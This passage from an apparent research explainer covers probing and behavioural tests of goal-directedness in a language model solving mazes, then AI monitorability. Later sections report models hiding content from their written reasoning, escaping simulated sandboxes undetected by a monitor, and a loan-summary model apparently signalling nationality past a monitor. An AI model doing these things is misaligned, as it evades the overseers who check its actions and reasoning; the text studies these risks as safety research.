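Another of their objections also applies to activations. A mouse that looks for cheese may represent only "something yellow". A probe could detect this representation with complete accuracy, but the tester would still have to look at the grid to learn that the yellow things are cheese.

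### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues tested one model's behaviour and probed its activations. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, a text picture of a maze and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model could always see the whole maze. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls with a single route between any two points.

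The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes and 78.7% of the time in the largest. It always did so on open floors, but did so 66.6% of the time with the densest walls. These declines could reflect either limited ability or weak pursuit of the goal.

The researchers then reflected the mazes, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which made the mazes harder. A model that relied on a habit such as "move right and down" would have done worse in some of these versions. None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on any measure. A small effect might have gone undetected, but the result counts against the simplest explanations based on fixed habits.

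In other mazes, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so it could pursue an intermediate goal when it needed to. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves in these mazes were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

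Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The model may instead have sometimes mistakenly believed it needed the key, since the prompt explained what keys and doors were for. In that case, it would still have been pursuing the stated goal. The moves alone don't show which explanation is right.

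### Recovering a map and a plan

To find out what information the model had, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations just before it began its written reasoning. Each probe took the activations and one square's coordinates, and predicted whether that square contained the model's current position, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces what they call a *cognitive map*.

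In 11 by 11 mazes, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, got 39.1% of squares right, while a small neural network used as a probe got 75.7%. The information was therefore present, but not in a simple form. However, the neural probe can do more calculation of its own, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already worked out the map.

The better probe's maps labelled the goal square correctly 83% to 99% of the time, depending on maze size, but often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The probe's single best guess for the goal's or the model's position was on average less than two steps from the true location, even in the largest mazes. It identified walls much less reliably.

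The researchers used these maps to reconsider the model's mistakes. If the decoded map places the goal one square too far left, a move that is wrong in the real maze may be right on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. This comparison helps separate mistaken beliefs from a failure to pursue the goal, but some of the matches must be coincidences. On an open floor, two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so many wrong moves would look right even on an unrelated map.

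Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze better than the decoded map. The decoded map became the better fit when the researchers counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions for the goal and the model. They interpret this as evidence that the model plans under uncertainty about where things are. But accepting more positions makes almost any move easier to justify, just as a longer list of goals does, so the improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison with random moves.

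The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations before and after the written reasoning. The table gives their best decoder's results and the accuracy of the maps.

| What the researchers tried to recover | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the squares | about 75% correct | about 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
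| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% of runs | less than before reasoning |

Random guessing would get the next move right 25% of the time and the next five moves right 0.1% of the time. But routes through a maze often continue in the same direction, so a decoder could beat guessing at five moves by predicting the first one and repeating it. The researchers worried instead that the decoder might be solving the maze itself. They made it predict all ten moves at once and found that a larger decoder did no better than a medium-sized one, which suggests that the decoder wasn't solving the maze.

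They propose that as the model reasons, its activations lose detail about the maze and the model's longer plans, and come to represent mainly the next move.

### Why readable information may not be in use

Suppose a robot records "target: room C" in a log every minute, but its wheels follow a fixed table of moves. A probe of its memory would read the target perfectly. Yet if someone changed the entry to "room B", the robot would still go to C, because the log has no effect on its movements.

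To find out whether information affects a model's behaviour, a tester therefore has to change that information. In *activation patching*, the tester runs the model on two slightly different inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. Arghal and colleagues used pairs of mazes that differed in the goal or the model's position. If the model relied on the map the probes had found, copying the activations encoding it should have changed the model's moves.

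When they replaced the activations of a single layer at the places in the text where their probes had read the map, the moves didn't change. The moves changed only when they replaced the activations of all layers at once, either at the text describing the maze or immediately before the model output its move. Replacing all layers at the description of the maze is close to giving the model a different maze, so an effect there is unsurprising.

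These results don't prove that the model ignores its map. It may store the same information in several places, so replacing one copy would make no difference. It can also refer back to the description of the maze while it reasons. The researchers describe the patching experiments as preliminary and say they haven't yet established a causal link between the representations and the behaviour.

Other experiments have established such a link. A 2023 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a small language model trained on the game Othello had an internal representation of the board, and that this representation causally affected the model's predictions. In several other studies, language models chose a later part of their output before writing the words that lead up to it, as a poet might choose a rhyme before writing the rest of the line. Such planning can take place within a single answer,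 so it isn't yet evidence of a goal that lasts through many actions.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives testers a simpler way to learn about their plans and beliefs. In the block-building tests, this text showed that Gemini 1.5 Pro had recognised the need for more measurements. Without it, someone might have concluded that the model didn't understand how averaging works.

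A common safeguard is to have one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But written reasoning now reveals less than it did. In AISI's December 2026 report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

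According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

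The researchers also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but couldn't see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs. The version of Mythos 5.2 tested had its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

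*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Gould, Ward, Woodruff and colleagues, measured a time horizon for tasks that models complete without writing any reasoning. Using more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, it found that this horizon had doubled roughly every year.

If models can do more of their thinking in their activations, they can also do more of their planning there, and testers will need better ways to detect it. However, solving a problem without writing out its reasoning doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal of its own.

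### Using the two kinds of test together

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decides whether to approve them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of the other nationalities in more critical language, and the second copy could respond to that. The model may have been trying to get a signal past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities without representing the monitor.

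They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining gets the door opened. A tester could test the loan model in a similar way by telling it that nobody checks the summaries any more. A model that had been hiding the applicants' nationalities might now mention them, while a model acting on reflex would keep the same wording. If the wording changed, patching could show whether information about the monitor was the cause.

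Behavioural experiments and probes can also support each other. Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether a probe detects strategic deception requires examples that are known to be strategic. A probe for goals also needs reliable examples, and behavioural experiments are one way to get them. A probe can then help explain a failure. If a model makes a bad move and its decoded map is wrong, it may have been mistaken about the maze. If the map is right, the tester has more reason to suspect poor planning or a competing goal.

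The combined evidence indicates that, in these mazes, GPT-OSS-20B's moves depend on where the goal is, that it will fetch a key to get there, and that its activations contain the rough position of the goal and some information about its next few moves. Its success rate alone would not support all of this. The evidence doesn't show that the model uses the information in its activations to choose its moves, or that it searches among possible plans, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires. To support the claim that it uses this information, researchers would have to change the goal's position in the activations, leave the written maze unchanged, and find that the model went to the new position.
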